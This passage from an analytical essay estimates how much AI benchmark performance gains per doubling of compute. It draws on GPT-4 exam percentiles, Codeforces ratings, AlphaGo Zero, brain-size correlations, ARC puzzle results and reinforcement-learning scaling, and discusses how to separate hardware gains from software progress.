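OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam results for GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, including percentiles (the percentage of human test-takers each model outscored). Greenblatt converted the percentiles to SD using a bell curve. On the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, GPT-3.5 was at the 40th percentile (0.25 SD below average) and GPT-4 at the 83rd (0.95 SD above), a gap of 1.2 SD. He used results for GPT-4 without image input because GPT-3.5 could not read images.

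The table adds four exams that Greenblatt did not use. The SAT and GRE are American admission tests for college and graduate school, and AP exams are end-of-course tests for high-school students. Where OpenAI gives a range of percentiles, the gap is between the midpoints.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Gap in SD | Used by Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 40 | 83 | 1.2 | Yes |
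| SAT reading and writing | 87 | 93 | 0.3 | Yes, averaged to 0.5 with mathematics |
| SAT mathematics | 70 | 89 | 0.7 | Yes |
| GRE quantitative | 25 | 62 | 1.0 | Yes |
| GRE verbal | 63 | 96 | 1.4 | Yes |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7 | 43–59 | 1.8 (Greenblatt gives 1.9) | Yes |
| GRE writing | 54 | 54 | 0 | No |
| AP English Literature | 8–22 | 8–22 | 0 | No |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10 | 90 | 2.6 | No |
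| Biology olympiad semifinal | 31–33 | 99–100 | 3.0 | No |

Greenblatt's five figures average 1.2 SD. To turn that into a rate, he needed the difference in effective compute between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but OpenAI did not publish either model's size or training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, and OpenAI charged about 20 times as much per token for GPT-4. Greenblatt infers that GPT-3.5 was about a tenth of the size and trained for about as long, which is not the best way to split compute between model size and training text. He therefore puts the gap in effective compute at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 tenfolds. That gives 0.8 to 1.2 SD per tenfold, or 0.24 to 0.36 SD per doubling.

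The choice of exams biases the figure upward. OpenAI's table has usable percentiles for both models on 25 exams, and the average gap is about 0.8 SD. Three of these exams cannot show improvement because both models earned the top grade. Without them the average is 0.9 SD, or 0.6 to 0.9 SD per tenfold. This is still rough, because AP exams have only five grades and a model can improve a good deal without reaching the next one.

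A gap in SD also depends on who else took the exam. According to *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023), GPT-3.5 scored at the 3rd percentile on an exam for plastic surgeons in training and GPT-4 at the 97th, a gap of 3.8 SD. This is three times the gap on the LSAT. The share of correct answers rose from 51% to 78%, which is a large but not extraordinary gain. The 1,255 trainees had all studied the same subject, so their scores were close together and one SD was only about 7 percentage points.

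*Brain in a Vat* (2023) objects that GPT-4 may seem to excel because it memorised material it had seen many times, not because it learned to reason. OpenAI tried to allow for this by scoring GPT-4 with and without the questions that had appeared in its training data, and reporting the lower score. This method catches repeated questions but not close variants. OpenAI also found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. This suggests that most of its exam ability came from pre-training, which used most of the compute, although better training text could also have contributed.

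Meta's Llama 3 models share a single recipe, so they can serve as a check. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports GRE verbal scores of 149, 166 and 166 for the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. One SD on this exam is about 8 points, based on the percentiles in OpenAI's table. The first step, of 3.5 doublings of computing power, added about 2.2 SD, and the second, of 2.3 doublings, added nothing. The exam's maximum of 170 may have limited the second gain. Despite the large difference between the steps, their average is 1.3 SD per tenfold, close to Greenblatt's figure. Gains in LSAT accuracy also slowed, from 5.8 percentage points per doubling to 3.0. On AP Calculus the three models scored 57%, 54% and 89%, but the margins of error, 10 to 16 points, are too wide to estimate the slope well.

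### Reasoning models on Codeforces

Greenblatt's second source is a series of three OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports their results in simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests and gives competitors a rating much like Elo. The simulations used the usual time limits and full set of tests. The last two columns below convert the paper's percentiles.

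| Model | Rating | Percentile | SD from average | Competitors ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 | 11 | −1.2 | 89% |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62 | 0.3 | 38% |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 | 1.2 | 11% |
| o3 (early version) | 2,724 | 99.8 | 2.9 | 0.2% |

Greenblatt describes each reasoning model as about 1 SD better than the one before. The percentiles give 0.9 SD for the first step and 1.7 for the second. He also reports steps of about 1 SD on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 is plausible. On those assumptions, each step is a tenfold increase in compute.

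These tenfold increases count only the compute used for reinforcement learning. Suppose that reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pre-training for o1-preview, 10% for o1 and 100% for o3. Total training compute would then have grown by only 9% in the first step and 82% in the second. Measured against total compute, the gains would be several SD per doubling, and nobody expects a developer to get that rate by scaling up reinforcement learning again. The figure of 1 SD per tenfold therefore describes a period when developers were expanding a small and neglected part of training. It might be a poor guide to what happens when all parts of training grow together.

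Some of the improvement may also have come from inference compute. OpenAI's version of o1 for programming contests reached the 93rd percentile. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests, and then choosing more carefully among many candidates, raised the same model to the 98th percentile, a gain of 0.6 SD without any more training.

The contest version also shows how much the comparison group matters. It was 2 SD above average on Codeforces but placed at the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the best school-age programmers.

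### One training run of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, learned only by playing against itself. Greenblatt read its rating off a published chart of one training run. The rating rose from about 2,400 Elo after 15 hours, which he takes to be roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player, to 4,000 after 40 hours, which he takes to be slightly above the best human player.

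If there are 100,000 serious players, the thousandth-best is 2.3 SD above average and the best is 4.3 SD above, a gap of 1.9 SD. With a million players, the gap is 1.7 SD. The program went from the level of the thousandth-best player to that of the best by training 2.7 times as long, a gain of 4 to 4.5 SD per tenfold increase in training, or 1.2 to 1.4 SD per doubling.

Greenblatt lowers this to between 2 and 4 SD. A network big enough to reach 4,000 Elo is bigger than necessary for 2,400, so a smaller one could probably have reached 2,400 with less compute. The true compute ratio between the two levels would then be more than 2.7. The final version of AlphaGo Zero had a larger network and seems to have used more compute to reach both levels, which suggests network size matters a lot here. Lowering the learning rate late in a run can also produce a burst of improvement that has little to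 do with the extra compute.

Jones's Hex results suggest how large the distortion might be. The best Hex programs at each level of training compute gained about 150 Elo per doubling, whereas the AlphaGo Zero run gained about 1,100. That sevenfold difference is hard to explain by the difference between Hex and Go alone.

Greenblatt adds that the gain might be closer to 1 SD per tenfold if the program could not search ahead during play. Go programs may therefore have advanced through much of the human range with the help of a perfect model of the rules, which is not available in most jobs.

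### Brain size and IQ

The highest estimate comes from people. Brain volume has an SD of about 12%, so a brain ten times the average size would be

ln 10 / ln 1.12 ≈ 20

Greenblatt takes the correlation between brain size and IQ to be about 0.3, so a person one SD above average in brain size is on average 0.3 SD above average in IQ. If training compute is proportional to brain size, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to 20 SD of brain size, which is worth 20 × 0.3 = 6 SD of IQ. That is 1.8 SD, or 27 IQ points, per doubling.

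Several corrections lower this estimate. A larger brain resembles a larger model, but a developer with ten times the compute would use only part of it to increase the model's size. Size and training text would each grow about 3.2-fold, which halves the figure to 3 SD. A larger brain may also gain synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, faster than volume, in which case 12% more volume represents more than 12% more computing power.

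The correlation may be lower than 0.3. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found 0.24. Different ways of analysing the data gave values from 0.10 to 0.37, and selective publication had somewhat inflated the result. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports 0.276 for a single sample of 18,426 people in the UK Biobank. Studies with better intelligence tests tend to find higher values, up to 0.39 according to *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, so 0.3 is not unreasonable.

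| Assumptions | SD of IQ per tenfold | SD of IQ per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.3, compute proportional to volume | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Correlation 0.24 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Correlation 0.3, synapses grow as volume^1.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Correlation 0.3, synapses grow as volume² | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Correlation 0.3, compute split between size and text | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Correlation 0.24, compute split between size and text | 2.4 | 0.7 |
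| Correlation 0.10, compute split between size and text | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Greenblatt gives 5 SD for the third row, but his assumption that 12% more volume means 19% more synapses leads to about 4. Accounting for training data would raise the estimate, because a developer can add training text along with size, while a person with a larger brain does not get more experience to learn from. Greenblatt's range is 2 to 6 SD.

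All these figures treat a correlation across people as if it were the effect of enlarging a brain. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, pointed out that good nutrition or resistance to parasites in childhood could produce both a larger brain and a higher IQ. Ageing shrinks the brain and lowers test scores partly for other reasons, so it could also contribute to the correlation in samples of mixed age. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, called the question of cause somewhat open and approached it by comparing siblings. Siblings grow up in the same home, so differences between homes cannot create a correlation between their brain sizes and their scores.

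Genetic studies support some causal effect. Because a child's surroundings cannot change inherited variants, *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* used variants linked to head size in infancy, and found that a larger head went with better test results. But the effect appears to explain little of the variation in intelligence. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* puts the genetic correlation between brain volume and intelligence at 0.24. Squaring this gives the share of genetic variation in intelligence that is associated with brain volume, about 6%. Men's brains are also substantially larger than women's on average, yet there is little or no difference in average intelligence, probably because differences in structure and connections compensate.

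Even if the estimated causal effect were correct, the calculation would apply it well beyond the range of human brain sizes. Almost everyone is within 3 SD of the average, and the largest brain in that range is only about twice the volume of the smallest, so the human data cover roughly one doubling. The calculation extends to more than three doublings above the average. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* quotes the researcher Balasubramanian, who thinks adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. Comparing species does not help much. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He concludes that the human record provides almost no quantitative evidence about the return on hardware alone.

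Greenblatt gives more weight to the record of AI models than to brains, but the brain figure still raises his estimate. He also expects returns to move towards the brain's rate once AI systems are well beyond human ability. The correlation is compatible with a rate of several SD per tenfold increase, but it is weak evidence for one.

### Standard deviations or ranks

Before settling on standard deviations, Greenblatt considered a model based on rank. In this model, once a system is in the top quarter or so of professionals, each tenfold increase in effective compute improves its rank 20-fold, or about 2.5-fold per doubling. Two tenfold increases would move a system from 2,000th in its field to 100th and then to 5th. To extend ranks past first place, he imagined many copies of the Earth, each with its own population. A system ten times better in rank than the best human would match the best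 person from ten Earths.

In the SD model, each tenfold increase adds 1.2 SD. The two models give similar results in the middle of the range but diverge more and more toward the top, because a bell curve thins out faster and faster. The table starts both models at 1 SD above average in a field of two million people.

| Tenfolds added | SD model: level | SD model: rank | Rank model: rank | Rank model: equivalent level |
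|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 SD | 317,000th | 317,000th | 1.0 SD |
| 1 | 2.2 SD | 28,000th | 16,000th | 2.4 SD |
| 2 | 3.4 SD | 670th | 790th | 3.4 SD |
| 3 | 4.6 SD | 4th | 40th | 4.1 SD |
| 4 | 5.8 SD | Best of 150 Earths | 2nd | 4.8 SD |
| 5 | 7.0 SD | Best of 390,000 Earths | Best of 10 Earths | 5.3 SD |

The share of people ahead of the system falls roughly as 10^(−a·x) in the rank model and as 10^(−(a·x)²) in the SD model, where x is the number of tenfold increases and a is a constant. A steady improvement in rank therefore means a smaller SD gain with each tenfold increase.

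Greenblatt thinks the Codeforces results favour the SD model. The share of competitors ranked above the AI fell 3.5-fold from o1-preview to o1 and 55-fold from o1 to o3, whereas the two gains in SD differed by less than a factor of two. But the rank model is meant to apply only within the top quarter, and o1-preview was outside it. Only the step from o1 to o3 can therefore test the rank model, and 55 is not very far from 20 given how uncertain the compute is.

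Greenblatt expects the rank model to do better in the range around the best humans, because AI systems have historically taken longer to pass through it than the SD model predicts. Beyond that range he finds the rank model too slow, and uses Go as his example. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now train with 10^25 FLOP is three to eight tenfolds of effective compute past the point where programs first beat the best human. He also thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. If each tenfold multiplies the number of Earths by 20, three tenfolds give only 8,000 Earths, so the rank model fails badly at the low end of his guess. The example doesn't count against the model at the high end, where eight tenfolds give 26 billion Earths.

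Neither model can be taken literally far above the human range. Greenblatt expects human variation to stop at around 7 to 9 SD above the median, because brains have physical limits no matter how large the population. Past that point, an SD, like an IQ of several hundred, measures an assumed underlying ability rather than a rank among people.

### Six tenfolds in a year

Greenblatt uses the rate to estimate how far AI systems would advance in the first year after they take over AI research. His median guess is that better software would produce six tenfold increases in effective compute that year, about as much as five years of progress at the earlier pace. At 1.2 SD each, these add 7.2 SD. He assumes the systems start below the best humans, by 0.5 SD in AI research and 1 SD in other fields, so they finish about 6 SD above them. That lead is larger than the best person's lead over the median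 in a field of two million people, which is about 5 SD.

Greenblatt starts with 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed and arrives at 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers. These final figures are rounded up. Tripling the number of copies and multiplying their speed by 1.25 six times gives 729 times as many copies at 3.8 times the speed, or about 2.8 billion workers.

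The rank model gives a much smaller advance from the same six tenfold increases. A system that began as the tenth-best AI researcher would end about 7.4 SD above the median, compared with 11.6 in the SD model. The assumed gain per tenfold increase matters nearly as much as the choice of model. At the 0.6 to 0.9 SD that the full list of exams supports, the SD model would put the systems roughly 3 to 5 SD above the best humans instead of 6.

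Greenblatt checks his result with a method that does not use compute. Suppose AI systems take two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its few best researchers, a gap he puts at 3 SD. Five years of progress would then add 7.5 SD, close to the earlier 7.2. But the two years are an assumption chosen for illustration, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. In a second example, AI systems cross the gap in one year because they have already tripled the pace of progress. That year equals three years of ordinary progress, so five ordinary years would add only about 5 SD.

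The practical value of a given number of SD also varies by field and skill level. In AI research, the best people seem to achieve far more than the median researcher with the same computers, which suggests that returns to skill are still high at the top of the human range. Greenblatt accepts that returns could fall sharply just beyond that range, and that in some fields being 6 SD better than the best human might not make much difference to the work.

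## ARC puzzles: computing spent on reasoning

Most of the rates so far concern training compute. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles similar to those in an IQ test, years of growth in training compute barely raised scores, but computing spent on reasoning raised them a great deal. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the non-profit foundation ARC Prize now runs the series.

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be that any area enclosed by green squares turns yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and colour in the whole answer. One wrong square makes the answer wrong. Guessing therefore earns practically no points, whereas it earns some on Mensa Norway's puzzles, which offer six shapes to choose from.

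### From GPT-3 to GPT-4o

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that on the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. GPT-4 was trained with about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, or six doublings. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute. If it was similar to GPT-4's, six doublings and four years of better software together added 5 points, or about 0.8 points per doubling.

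OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 76% in December 2024. ARC Prize concluded that nobody could have reached such a score by putting more compute into GPT-4. The older models' low scores don't prove this, because a score near zero is at the flat end of the logistic curve. Suppose GPT-3 would have solved one puzzle in a thousand on a much longer test. The odds of success would then have risen about 53-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and another six doublings of compute at the same rate would have raised the score from 5% to about 73%. The timing is better evidence, because the o3 result came only seven months after GPT-4o's release, and frontier training compute little more than doubles in that time.

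Other methods can also solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Simple programs that try huge numbers of possible rules had scored up to 50% years earlier, and a combination of many low-compute competition entries scored 81%. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version trained without them for comparison. Some of the o3 preview's 71-point lead over GPT-4o may therefore come from familiarity with the format.

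### A thousand attempts at each puzzle

ARC Prize tested the o3 preview at two settings that OpenAI specified. The model made 6 attempts at each puzzle in one setting and 1,024 in the other. The second setting used about 172 times as much inference compute, or 7.4 doublings.

| Puzzles | Number | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set | 100 | 75.7% | 87.5% | 1.6 |
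| Public set | 400 | 82.8% | 91.5% | 1.2 |

The semi-private set has only 100 puzzles, so each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, and the gain of 1.6 points per doubling could easily be off by half a point. The public figure may be too low, because ARC Prize's token counts for that set differ by a factor of only 86, which would raise the gain to 1.4 points per doubling.

On the semi-private set, the model wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both computing settings, so all of the extra computing went into more attempts. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system searched for its final answer. The cost per puzzle, at the prices of a later OpenAI model, rose from about $27 to $4,560, while people solved the puzzles for about $5 each.

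A high starting score explains only part of the small gain. Each doubling multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.11. Even from a starting score of 50%, where the logistic curve is steepest, a doubling would add just 2.7 points.

### Longer reasoning

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, and users could choose how much effort it put into reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives results for this model and the smaller o4-mini on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format.

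| Change from low to medium effort | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | $1.22 to $2.52 | $0.05 to $0.23 |
| Score on ARC-AGI-2 | 1.9% to 2.9% | 1.6% to 2.3% |
| Score on ARC-AGI-1 | 41% to 53% | 21% to 42% |

Each model has one price per token, so cost can be used to measure inference compute. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 gained about 1 point per doubling of compute and o4-mini 0.3, but these gains amount to about one puzzle out of 120. On ARC-AGI-1, if costs rose in the same proportion, o3 gained about 11 points per doubling and o4-mini about 10. Longer reasoning in the middle of the scale added around six times as many points per doubling as extra attempts near the top. The starting score explains some of this difference, but longer reasoning also raised the odds of success faster, multiplying them by about 1.6 per doubling.

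More reasoning effort helps only up to a point. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but they tended to be the easier puzzles, so comparing this score with the one at the medium setting would be misleading. On puzzles it solved at both settings, it used more tokens at high effort. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the usual pattern across models as a curve that levels off as thinking time increases.

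### Cost and score on ARC-AGI-2

By December 2025, the best entry in ARC Prize's yearly competition had scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a puzzle, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20. ARC Prize reported that a system from the company Poetiq, built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had reached 54% at about $30. It used a refinement loop, which repeatedly improves a candidate solution to one puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) called such loops the defining theme of the year.

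The score rose by 30 points between the cheapest and most expensive of these results, which were 7.2 doublings of cost apart, or about 4 points per doubling. That rate describes the options a buyer had at the time. It does not show how much one system would gain from a doubling, because each result came from a different model and method, and the competition used its own set of puzzles.

Models released in 2026 left much less room for improvement. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at maximum, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders. The extra effort did not raise its score on ARC-AGI-1. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5%, so that test can no longer show what a doubling of computing power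 is worth to a leading model.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so a model can finish a game and still lose points for wasted moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

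A model plays through a harness, which is software that passes it each new screen, carries out its moves and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and total cost of the semi-private test at six levels of reasoning effort.

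| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

These results can't be turned into a meaningful gain per doubling of cost, because more effort mostly made the test cheaper. With the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort added 45 points and cut the cost by about a third. A model that does more reasoning on each move probably makes fewer bad moves and finishes sooner. More effort per move can therefore reduce total inference compute, which doesn't happen on a puzzle with a single answer.

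The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, a difference of almost one doubling.

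OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score rose to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens, a gain of 25 points with 2.6 fewer doublings of tokens. The software multiplier A applies to inference as well as training, and here the new settings raised it without any change to the model.

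OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a large effect too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's defence that leaving out each provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair. A common harness works well for comparing models, but a developer's own harness is closer to what its customers use.

Mixing scores from different harnesses produces false trends. Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain for two months. Higher spending doesn't explain the gain, because The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the cost of Sol's run at close to $20,000, compared with $26,098 for Astra's, a difference of only 0.4 doublings.

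### Scaling reinforcement learning

A model's ability to use long reasoning comes largely from reinforcement learning, and developers can increase the compute for that stage separately. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts in which the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the axes, so outsiders could at best judge relative increases.

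Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, replaced such charts with a formula. They measured the pass rate, the share of answers a model gets right, on 1,000 problems held back from training. The model answered each problem 16 times, and they repeated the test every 100 training steps. An S-shaped curve fitted the results more stably than the power laws used for pre-training:

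R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ the pass rate at the start, and A the ceiling that the pass rate approaches (not the software multiplier). C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Rearranging gives

(R − R₀)/(A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

so each doubling multiplies the ratio of the gain already made to the gain still to come by 2^B. This is the logistic curve again, running from R₀ to A instead of from 0% to 100%. The table uses invented values (R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1) to show what that means for a doubling.

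| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Pass rate | Gain from the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 28.0% | 5.3 points |
| ½ | 33.3% | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 40.0% | 6.7 points |
| 2 | 46.7% | 5.3 points |
| 4 | 52.0% | 3.6 points |
| 8 | 55.6% | 2.1 points |

The formula separates how fast a training recipe learns from how high its performance can eventually go, which a short experiment can confuse. A recipe that learns quickly may have a low ceiling, so the better recipe in a short trial may be the worse one at full scale. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) covers this work, which used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, and reports that model size made the most difference. A large model matched one with 8 billion parameters after a sixth of the reinforcement learning, a saving of 2.6 doublings, not counting the extra computing needed to pre-train the large model.

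The held-back problems were the same kind as the training problems, so the curve shows how well a model learns what developers train it on. Improvement on ARC or in office work could be much smaller.

Most developers can't afford to train until the curve flattens, so some researchers fit a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which gives the same gain for every doubling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two formulas and finds that both explain more than 99% of the variation within the fitted data, on average. Beyond those data, predictions in mathematics were highly reliable up to one further doubling of compute, but predictions in coding and planning were less reliable. In the invented example, a line through the middle of the curve would add 6.7 points with each doubling and predict a pass rate of 67% at 16 times C_mid, while the S-shaped curve gives 58% and can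 never exceed 60%.

### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning scales badly. By his reading of OpenAI's o1 charts, raising the AIME score from about 20% to 80% takes roughly 100 times as much inference compute, or roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. That is about 9 points per doubling of inference compute and 4.5 per doubling of reinforcement-learning compute. These rates are rough because they come from one model, one contest and charts without units.

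A gain of 4.5 points is close to the 5 points per doubling of training compute that Denain found on MATH Level 5. But the gain per doubling of total training compute falls once reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of training. Increasing it from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute only doubles total training compute, as in the Codeforces example, and adds 30 points. Another hundredfold increase would add at most 30 points but multiply the total by 50, so the gain per doubling of total compute would drop from about 30 points to about 5.

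Ord also argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well. If so, much of the benefit requires paying for extra computing on every answer, whereas a developer pays for a larger pre-training run only once.

How much this matters depends on how much people use the model. At Ord's rates, quadrupling the computing power used for reinforcement learning raises the score as much as doubling the computing power used for inference. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and inference in 2025, and final training runs took about a tenth of its research spending in 2024. Even if reinforcement learning made up that whole tenth, quadrupling it would add only about 30% of a year's inference spending, while doubling the computing power behind every answer would add 100%. Reinforcement learning would be the cheaper way to gain the same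 points if answers did not also get longer, but Ord doubts that this condition would hold.

Epoch AI replied to Ord in 2026 about how long the extra inference cost lasts. Results on ARC-AGI-2 offer some evidence that the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, o3 scored 2.9% at $2.52 a puzzle. Eight months later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and a competition entry scored 24% at 20 cents. Practice on ARC-style puzzles may have contributed to these gains, so prices for other kinds of reasoning could fall more slowly.

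The best results at any given time have remained expensive. Poetiq's 54% cost about 14 times as much per puzzle as Claude Opus 4.5's 37.6%, and running leading models on ARC-AGI-3 cost tens of thousands of dollars. Ord's concern therefore applies most to developers and customers who want a new ability as soon as it exists. Those who can wait may pay far less within a year, if prices elsewhere fall as they did on ARC-AGI-2.

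## Why hardware growth alone does not extend the trends

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion operations a second to match the human brain, and forecast that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010. They did so early, and by 2008 IBM's Roadrunner had passed a quadrillion operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, though the two kinds of operation are not strictly comparable. Human-level AI did not follow, because nobody knew how to write the software; researchers did not publish the transformer until 2017.

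Moravec's estimate also covered only the computing needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more. At 10^15 operations a second, Roadrunner would have needed nine and a half years to perform the 3 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3.

Fitting a trend line to test scores plotted against computing power repeats part of Moravec's mistake, because it attributes to hardware the gains that came from better software over the same years.

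### The size of the error

If the logarithm of training compute grows by g_C a year and that of the software multiplier A by g_A, the general formula makes the score rise by k·(g_C + g_A). A trend against compute alone divides that rise by g_C, which gives

k·(g_C + g_A)/g_C = k·(1 + g_A/g_C)

The true slope is k, so the trend overstates the effect of compute by the factor 1 + g_A/g_C.

Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so g_C = ln 5 = 1.61. If better software doubles the value of each operation every year, g_A = ln 2 = 0.69 and the factor 1 + g_A/g_C is 1.43. The best score on TrackingAI's offline IQ test rose by 15 to 20 points a year. Physical compute doubles 2.32 times a year, so the score rose by 6.5 to 8.6 points per doubling. Dividing by 1.43 gives a gain of 4.5 to 6 points from one more doubling with software fixed.

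The inflated figure does not distort forecasts as long as software and compute keep growing in the same proportion, because multiplying it by future compute growth also counts the gains from software. When the proportion changes, the forecast is wrong. Suppose developers stopped raising their spending and training compute grew only with chip performance per dollar, by 0.58 doublings a year. The inflated rate would predict a gain of 3.7 to 5 IQ points a year. The actual gain would be 2.6 to 3.5 points if software also stopped improving, or 7 to 9.5 points if software kept doubling.

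Growth in the capability index can be split the same way. Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At their average slope within the Llama families, k = 0.168, a fivefold increase in compute adds 0.27 units. They separately estimated that software improvements would add about 0.30 units a year even if training compute stayed constant. The two parts add up to slightly more than 0.55 because the software estimate uses only models with known training compute.

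| Source of k | From compute | From software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (first generation) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 2 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.30 | 52% |

An analyst who credited the whole 0.55 to hardware would get 0.24 units per doubling, about twice the 0.12 measured within families.

### Estimating software progress

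The correction depends on how fast software improves, measured by how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Estimates of this rate differ widely. In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho divides the methods for estimating it into two groups.

The simpler way to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given capability level falls is to find the models that reached that level with less and less compute and draw a line through them. Few models have both a known training compute and a suitable score, so a single pair of models can largely determine the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models alone would imply a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold a year (5^12).

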